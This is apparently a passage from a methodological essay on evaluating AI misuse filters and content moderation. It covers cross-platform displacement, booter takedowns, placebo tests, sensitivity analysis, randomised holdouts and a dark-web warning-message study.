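Files are easier to track across platforms than people. Journalists at 404 Media had a list of models that Civitai had deleted, including each file's hash, a code calculated from its contents. *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they used the names, old links and hashes to find over 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face, another model-sharing site. Many had names such as "Test model", so a search for celebrities' names would have missed them. However, a hash identifies only exact copies, so it won't match a model that has been retrained.

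A developer can follow accounts across its own platforms. It can fix lists of accounts before the rollout, as it does to account for changes in the user mix, and then check whether people who misused Platform A now misuse Platforms B to E more than similar people from a platform without the filter do. Following people to other companies' services requires sharing data about them, which raises privacy problems. People who open new accounts also drop out of the count.

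The other option is to analyse total misuse on a whole group of platforms as one series, with controls from outside the group. Movement within the group then cancels out, and the opening example gives the correct −4. The drawback is that noise in the total can hide the effect of a filter on one platform. In the earlier pooling example, the filter prevented 600 events on Platform A, and the five platforms together would have had 20,000 events without it. If only A had the filter, the total would fall by just 3%, even if none of the 600 events moved to the other four platforms. That change is too small to detect when the forecast of the total has a standard error of 5%. The group total also misses misuse that moves to a rival's model outside the group or to a model run on a personal computer.

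### Takedowns of criminal services

Police actions against booters show how much the effect on a platform can differ from the total effect. Booters are websites that sell attacks which knock a victim offline by flooding it with traffic. In December 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 of the largest booters. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found that 25 of them came back under new domains, half of those within 19 hours. Visits to the revived sites settled 80% to 90% below their earlier level.

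Visits to the seized booter sites fell sharply, but the total number of attacks fell much less and recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues fitted a seasonal model to four sets of attack records, and its coefficients correspond to falls of 13% to 43% during the weeks they chose for the effect. These figures may be too large, because attacks in two of the four datasets fell by about as much around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers also chose the length of the effect partly by testing which period fitted best. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect on the total number of attacks, and all 11 booters returned.

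The police redirected the seized domains to a page that recorded visits. About a quarter of the 653,107 internet addresses in the records visited more than one seized site, which suggests that many customers were looking for alternatives. Some of the others may have moved to the two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of all the attacks that booters reported and survived both waves. The records do not include visits to those two.

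Displacement can also take different routes after similar interventions. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) likewise found only a temporary fall in attack traffic after the FBI seized 15 booter sites in December 2018. Much of the business then moved to a large surviving booter, whereas the recovery after the 2022 seizures came mainly from small new sites. An analyst who relied on the 2018 pattern and watched only the largest surviving site would have missed most of the displacement in 2022.

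## Testing the method, and randomising the rollout

Platform A's filter was on during the forecast weeks, so nobody can check the forecast of how much misuse there would have been without it. An analyst can instead run the same model on weeks, platforms and kinds of misuse that the filter did not affect, where the true effect is zero. The errors in these placebo tests indicate how far off the real estimate might be.

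### False rollout dates

The analyst picks a date before the real rollout, fits the model to the data from before that date, and forecasts the next 12 weeks. If the developer has two years of records, the second year contains four separate 12-week stretches that can serve as false post-periods. For each one, the analyst makes forecasts for all five platforms and pools the results using the weights from the real analysis.

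| False post-period | Pooled log rate ratio | Apparent change in misuse |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.09 | −9% |
| Second | +0.04 | +4% |
| Third | +0.12 | +13% |
| Fourth | −0.06 | −6% |

The typical size of these errors (root mean square) is 0.083, compared with the 0.040 expected from the platforms' standard errors if the errors were independent. The excess suggests a shared error with a standard deviation of about 0.073, since 0.040² + 0.073² = 0.083². Combining this in the same way with the pooled estimate's standard error raises the standard error from 0.051 to 0.089, and the 95% interval then runs from 30% less misuse to almost no change. Testing each platform separately could have missed the shared error, because each error might look normal for its platform even though all five had the same sign.

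Four test periods are still very few. The 95% interval for the typical error runs from about 0.05 to 0.24.

False dates chosen at random mostly fall in ordinary months, whereas real rollouts often follow a jump in misuse. The analyst should therefore include past dates when misuse had just jumped and the developer did nothing. If the forecast is regularly too high after those jumps, it will probably also be too high after the jump before the real rollout.

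A delay between the decision to intervene and the intervention taking effect can serve as a placebo test. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* starts its post-period when a fact-checking note on X was first rated "helpful", but the note typically appeared on the post about an hour later. Any effect estimated in that first hour would have been an error. A developer can run the same test if it records both when it decided to launch a filter and when the filter went live.

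### Untreated platforms, unaffected outcomes and omitted data

The analyst can also keep the real date and analyse an untreated platform as if it had received the filter. If misuse on Platform F falls 10% below its forecast that week, a company-wide change may have lowered misuse everywhere, or news of the filter may have deterred people on F as well. If misuse rises above the forecast, people may have moved to F from the treated platforms. The test can reveal that there is a problem, but it can't identify the cause.

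In *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) used untreated forums in this way to study the quarantines of r/The_Donald and of r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum. They compared each with 100 other forums over the same dates. Posting in r/TheRedPill fell by 52.4%, which stood out from the changes in its comparison forums, but the 3.8% rise in r/The_Donald was not unusual among the changes in its own.

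The choice of forums weakens the comparison. The researchers picked those with the largest shares of users who also posted in the quarantined forum, and these are likely destinations for anyone who left it. They also excluded forums that Reddit had banned or quarantined by the time of the analysis. That may have removed the forums with the most drastic changes and made the normal spread look too small.

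Trujillo and Cresci's BSTS analysis of the r/The_Donald quarantine found 10.7% fewer comments, whereas Chandrasekharan and colleagues found slightly more posting. The two studies used slightly different measures of activity, covered 30 weeks and 180 days respectively on each side of the quarantine, and projected the earlier trend differently. Because such choices can change the sign of an estimate, it is worth running more than one model.

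Placebo tests on untreated units also show that a good fit in the pre-period doesn't guarantee accurate predictions afterwards. Ferguson and Ross (2020) revisited a well-known study of California's 1989 tobacco control programme in *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error*. They built a synthetic control for Virginia, which had no such programme. The control matched Virginia's tobacco sales closely before 1989 but predicted them poorly in 2000. A different set of weights would have predicted 2000 exactly and fitted the earlier years only marginally worse, but nobody could have known in advance to choose those weights.

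A kind of misuse that the filter doesn't target can serve as an unaffected outcome instead of a control. If the filter targets weapons requests, an apparent 10% fall in fraud on the treated platforms would suggest that the users, price or detector had changed, which may also have lowered the weapons series.

*Causal Data Fusion for Panel Data without a Pre-Intervention Period* (2024) left out each control in turn to check whether its forecast depended on any one of them, and got similar results. The analyst can do the same with platforms in the second stage. In the running example, the pooled estimate of −0.18 becomes −0.15 without Platform C and −0.22 without Platform D, and the other three omissions give values in between, so no single platform produces the result. Leaving out one platform at a time would not reveal a bias that all five share.

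### Adding a known effect to old data

To learn what size of effect the analysis can detect, the analyst takes an old 12-week stretch and deletes each recorded misuse event with a probability of, say, 19%. The model should then estimate a 19% reduction. Repeating this for many stretches and several effect sizes gives the power at each size, which is the share of runs where the interval excludes zero.

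If the errors are normally distributed, power is approximately Φ(|θ|/s − 1.96), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ is the true log rate ratio and s is its standard error. With Platform A's standard error of 0.08, the analysis would detect a 19% reduction about 75% of the time, but a 10% reduction only 26% of the time. When power is low, statistically significant estimates also tend to exaggerate the effect. If the filter cuts misuse by 10%, the significant estimates will average about 19%, because only overestimates are large enough to reach significance.

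The analyst should measure a method's false alarm rate before its power, because a method that often finds effects in unaltered data will also seem good at finding real ones. In simulations from *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis*, CausalImpact, even without its default prior, reported an overall effect in 20% of datasets that had none, instead of the expected 5%.

Outsiders can practise on *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of 25 moderation actions on Reddit with messages from three months before and after each. The three months before each action are a short period to split at a false date. The dataset includes only users who posted at least ten messages in the moderated forum during those months, and selecting users this way exaggerates later declines, as with the core users of r/The_Donald.

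### How much bias the pooled estimate can withstand

In a sensitivity analysis, if all five platform estimates contain the same bias b, the corrected estimate is −0.18 − b. The table uses the Hartung–Knapp interval with its width unchanged.

| Shared bias (b) | Corrected estimate | Change in misuse | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.18 | −17% | −28% to −3% |
| −0.05 | −0.13 | −12% | −24% to +2% |
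| −0.10 | −0.08 | −8% | −20% to +7% |
| −0.18 | 0 | 0% | −14% to +16% |

A bias of −0.18 would account for the whole estimated effect, and one just beyond −0.03 makes the interval include zero. A small change in measurement could produce the smaller bias. If false alarms are negligible and the detector's true positive rate on the treated platforms drops from 80% to 77% on the rollout date, recorded misuse falls by nearly 4% with no change in behaviour. A drop to 67% would account for the whole estimate. Displacement that raises every control series by 20% would also account for it, if the controls' coefficients add up to one.

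Ferguson and Ross propose judging such figures against placebo errors. Their method finds the smallest forecasting error that would make a zero effect plausible, then counts how many untreated units have errors at least that large. On Platform A, where the filter seems to have lowered the rate from 32 to 26, the forecast would have to be 6 too high for the filter to have had no effect. An error that large is unlikely if the typical placebo error is 2, but not if it is 7.

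In the example, all four placebo errors for the pooled estimate are larger than 0.03 but smaller than 0.18 in size. A reduction is still the best guess, but the data do not rule out that the filter did nothing. The bias could also go the other way, in which case the filter reduced misuse by more than estimated.

### What none of the checks can test

Every placebo test uses data without the mitigation, so it can't detect another change that coincided with the mitigation's deployment. This leaves two premises largely untested on the treated platforms: that the measure of misuse stayed stable, and that nothing else changed at the same time. The other premises can be only partly tested.

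| Premise | Check that may expose a failure | Failure that can pass every check |
|---|---|---|
| Stable measure | Another kind of misuse, counted by the same detector | Only the detector for the targeted misuse changes |
| Unaffected controls | Leaving out one control at a time | Blocked users spread evenly over all the controls |
| Stable relation between series | False rollout dates | The relation changes after the real rollout |
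| Unrelated rollout date | False dates just after old jumps in misuse | The developer acted on a warning that is not in the data |
| No other change | Untreated platforms and unaffected outcomes | Another new rule affects only the targeted misuse on the treated platforms |
| Errors that platforms do not share | Pooling the placebo estimates | The first shared shock comes after the rollout |

Human labels from both periods, a log of every product change and a search for displaced misuse provide better evidence on these points than more runs of the model.

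### Comparisons with randomised experiments

Researchers can test a non-randomised method by applying it to data from an experiment and checking whether it gives the same answer as the experiment. The largest comparisons of this kind come from advertising. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 experiments in which Facebook had randomly assigned users to a test group that could see a campaign or a control group that never saw it. The researchers set the control group aside and compared people in the test group who had seen the advertisement with those who had not, adjusting for their characteristics. In half of the studies, every method misjudged the percentage increase in purchases by a factor of three. Most of the errors were overestimates.

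In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the comparison with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 characteristics of each user. They tried both matching users by their estimated chance of seeing the advertisement and a newer method called double machine learning. The table gives the median increase estimated with each approach.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
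|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Facebook's system selects who sees an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, and the researchers could not fully reconstruct that selection. A developer that compared people who triggered a misuse filter with people who did not would face a similar problem. But neither study tested a forecast of a whole platform over time, so these errors are a poor guide to the likely size of the error in a BSTS estimate.

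Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, addressed that question more directly. They used the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which the state allocated access to public health insurance by lottery. An interrupted time series without a control group would have given large, statistically significant effects with the wrong sign. A BSTS model without control series is open to the same kind of error.

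The most direct test of CausalImpact's method is still Brodersen and colleagues' analysis of an advertising campaign, in which the method's estimate came within about 4% of the estimate from an experiment. But the test covered only one campaign, and the method's developers ran it themselves.

### Ways to randomise

**User holdouts.** New models, news and price changes affect the holdout and everyone else on the platform at the same time, so the developer can compare misuse in the two groups without a forecast. The developer should assign accounts, rather than conversations, to the groups, or people could get around the filter by starting a new conversation. Facebook can keep each person in the same group on every device because people must log in. In the running example, only Platforms A, C and E require users to sign in, so a holdout would be harder to run on B and D.

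Suppose 10% of Platform A's accounts go without the filter for 12 weeks and produce a million of its 10 million conversations. At the rates in the example, there would be 320 misuse events in the holdout and 2,340 among everyone else. If events were independent, the log rate ratio would have a standard error of 0.06. But a few people often cause many events, which almost tripled the standard error in the Grok data. The same increase here would bring it to about 0.17, roughly twice the forecast's 0.08. A holdout removes bias but may well be less precise than the forecast. Holding out half of the accounts would lower the standard error to about 0.11.

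A stepped-wedge rollout staggers the mitigation across platforms in random order. Five platforms with five different start dates can go in 120 orders, so a permutation test can give a p-value as low as 1/120. This design also works where people don't sign in, but it doesn't prevent misuse from moving to platforms that don't have the mitigation yet.

**Random switching by day.** The developer can turn the filter on and off at random on one platform. This needs no other platform, but effects can carry over from one day to the next. Suppose the filter lowers the misuse rate from 32 to 26, and people make up for two of the six blocked events the next day if the filter is off. Days without the filter will then have a rate of 34 if they follow a day with it, and 32 otherwise. If these two kinds of unfiltered day are equally common, their average rate is 33, and the filter seems to cut misuse by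 21% instead of 19%. Switching by week and ignoring the first day or two after each change reduces this error, though some people may still learn to wait for an unfiltered week.

In **shadow mode**, the filter scores live traffic without blocking anything. The developer can see how many harmful requests it would have stopped, and how many harmless ones it would have blocked by mistake, before it affects any users. Like rerunning stored conversations, shadow mode can't measure retries, deterrence or displacement, because the filter hasn't refused anyone.

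Shadow mode is most useful inside a holdout. If the filter also scores the holdout's requests, without acting on them, the analyst can identify the accounts in both groups that triggered it at least once and compare their behaviour from the first trigger onward. The filter has treated both groups alike until then, so these accounts should still be comparable. Leaving out the many accounts that never trigger the filter removes noise. Facebook's experiments use similar information. Its system identifies when a person in the control group would have seen the campaign's advertisement and shows the next one in line instead.

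### Objections to withholding a safeguard

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, raise two objections to randomising moderation. Leaving some users unmoderated means leaving up content that may harm others, and malicious people may exploit the lack of moderation.

A holdout causes real harm, and how much depends on the type of misuse. The 10% holdout on Platform A would allow about 60 extra events in 12 weeks. That may be acceptable for learning whether the filter works if the events are clumsy phishing emails, but if each is a sexualised image of a real person, it means up to 60 more victims, none of whom agreed to take part. Getting consent from users doesn't answer this objection, because the people at risk are often not users. A holdout is hard to defend for misuse that could kill many people, and it would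 also be nearly useless, because such misuse is probably too rare to appear in it.

The case for randomising is much stronger when the developer can't protect everyone at once. In the running example, the filter takes four months to reach all five platforms. Randomising the order doesn't lengthen the rollout, but it does mean the developer can't choose to start with the platform where misuse is worst. The developer can agree in advance to abandon the random order if misuse on a waiting platform passes a set level. It can also compare two versions of a safeguard, so that nobody goes without one.

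The risk of exploitation is partly avoidable. If each new account has a 10% chance of entering the holdout, someone who opens ten accounts has a 65% chance of getting at least one without the filter. The developer can prevent this by drawing the holdout only from accounts that existed before the experiment and by not announcing the experiment. People can still buy or borrow old accounts, so the holdout should be short.

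Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used Facebook's existing thresholds to study moderation without withholding it from anyone. Facebook scores comments for violence and incitement, hides those above one threshold and deletes those above a higher one. Comments just above and just below a threshold are very similar, so they compared what happened after each. In 412 million comments from the summer of 2022, deletion reduced later rule-breaking in threads with 20 or fewer comments, even among participants other than the deleted comment's author. Hiding comments had small effects that were not statistically significant.

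A developer could similarly follow people whose requests scored just above or just below a filter's threshold. Comparing the two groups would estimate the effect of blocking a borderline request, but the most harmful requests usually score far above the threshold, and the people who make them may respond differently to being blocked.

### What random order adds to pooling

Randomising the rollout by lottery removes the bias that platforms share when every rollout follows a peak in misuse. A platform may still receive the filter at its peak by chance, but chance timing is as likely to hide an effect as to exaggerate it, and the analyst can account for it in the uncertainty interval.

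Holdouts on every platform also remove the effect of shocks that the platforms share. If a new model version changes misuse by 10% in both the treated and holdout groups on all five platforms, the change cancels out of every log rate ratio, so adding platforms again makes the average more precise.

The developer could then say that the filter caused the average reduction on these five platforms during those months. But nobody chose the platforms themselves at random, so the lottery doesn't show how the filter would perform on a sixth. Randomising also doesn't correct for displacement, or for a detector or price change introduced at the same time as the filter.

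A developer with many business customers could run holdouts on some of them and use the results to predict the effect on others. Gordon and Moakler (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, did this with 2,226 advertising experiments at Meta. Their model predicted the true effect from figures available for any campaign, such as how many people clicked shortly before buying. On experiments not used to train it, the model explained 88% of the variation in extra sales per dollar, compared with 19% for the industry's standard measure. Five platforms are far too few to train such a model. Even with hundreds of customers, those that agree to an experiment may differ from those that refuse.

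### Warning messages on Ahmia

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) combined randomisation with a time series to test new wording for a warning on Ahmia, a dark web search engine. Ahmia helps people find sites on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. It blocks searches that contain any of 1,281 terms associated with child sexual abuse material and shows the warning, with links to help, instead of results.

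The study compared the 70 days before 1 September 2025 with the 70 days starting on that date. During the campaign, Ahmia used nine messages. One was neutral, and the other eight stressed the law, harm to children, control over one's behaviour or personal distress, each in a positive and a negative version. For nine days, everyone saw the same message on a given day, and the message changed daily in a fixed order. On the tenth day, the message was chosen at random for each warning. Repeating this ten-day cycle over 70 days put each condition on every day of the week exactly once.

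The two periods included 19.6 million searches and 3.1 million warnings. The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% to 15.67%. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click.

| Comparison | Design | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective message against neutral | Seven randomised days | 1.76 (1.66 to 1.86) |
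| Most effective message against neutral | Whole campaign | 1.60 (1.34 to 1.90) |
| Least effective message against neutral | Seven randomised days | 1.12 (1.06 to 1.19) |
| Least effective message against neutral | Whole campaign | 1.11 (1.00 to 1.22) |
| Campaign against the period before | Interrupted time series | 2.01 (1.74 to 2.31) |

The estimated effects of wording are similar for the randomised days and the whole campaign. In both, the negative message about harm to children produced the most clicks. The intervals for the randomised days are probably too narrow, because the model treats every warning as independent, though one person may have triggered many. Ahmia keeps no identifiers that would let the researchers check whether this happened.

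The time series measures the combined effect of the new messages and a new page layout, because Ahmia also redesigned the page on launch day. The old page stacked several panels of links, while the new one put a single help programme first. The neutral message got clicks on 12.17% of warnings on the randomised days, up from 8.73% before the campaign. About half of the total rise therefore occurred without any of the eight persuasive messages. Ó Ciardha and colleagues tentatively attribute this part to the new layout. An analyst with only the time series might have attributed the whole rise to the persuasive wording.

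Clicks on help links don't measure misuse, and the rate of banned searches barely changed. From the study's totals, banned searches were 15.83% of all searches before the campaign and 15.84% during it. Warnings rose by 15%, but so did searches. The interrupted time series gave an odds ratio of 0.92 at launch, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. That means anything from a 22% fall to an 11% rise in the rate, so a reduction as large as the 19% on Platform A would fit the data.

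The data from the randomised days can't show whether the warnings reduced banned searches. The same person could see a different message after each search, and without identifiers the researchers couldn't link a message to what that person searched for next. The rotation by day showed no clear difference between messages either, but one day's message may still affect people's searches the next day. Every group saw a warning, and Ahmia blocked the results in both periods, so the study compares versions of a safeguard and doesn't estimate how many searches the safeguard itself prevents. Randomly assigning messages to whole weeks would better test how the wording affects searches, though detecting a small effect would take many more than 20 weeks.
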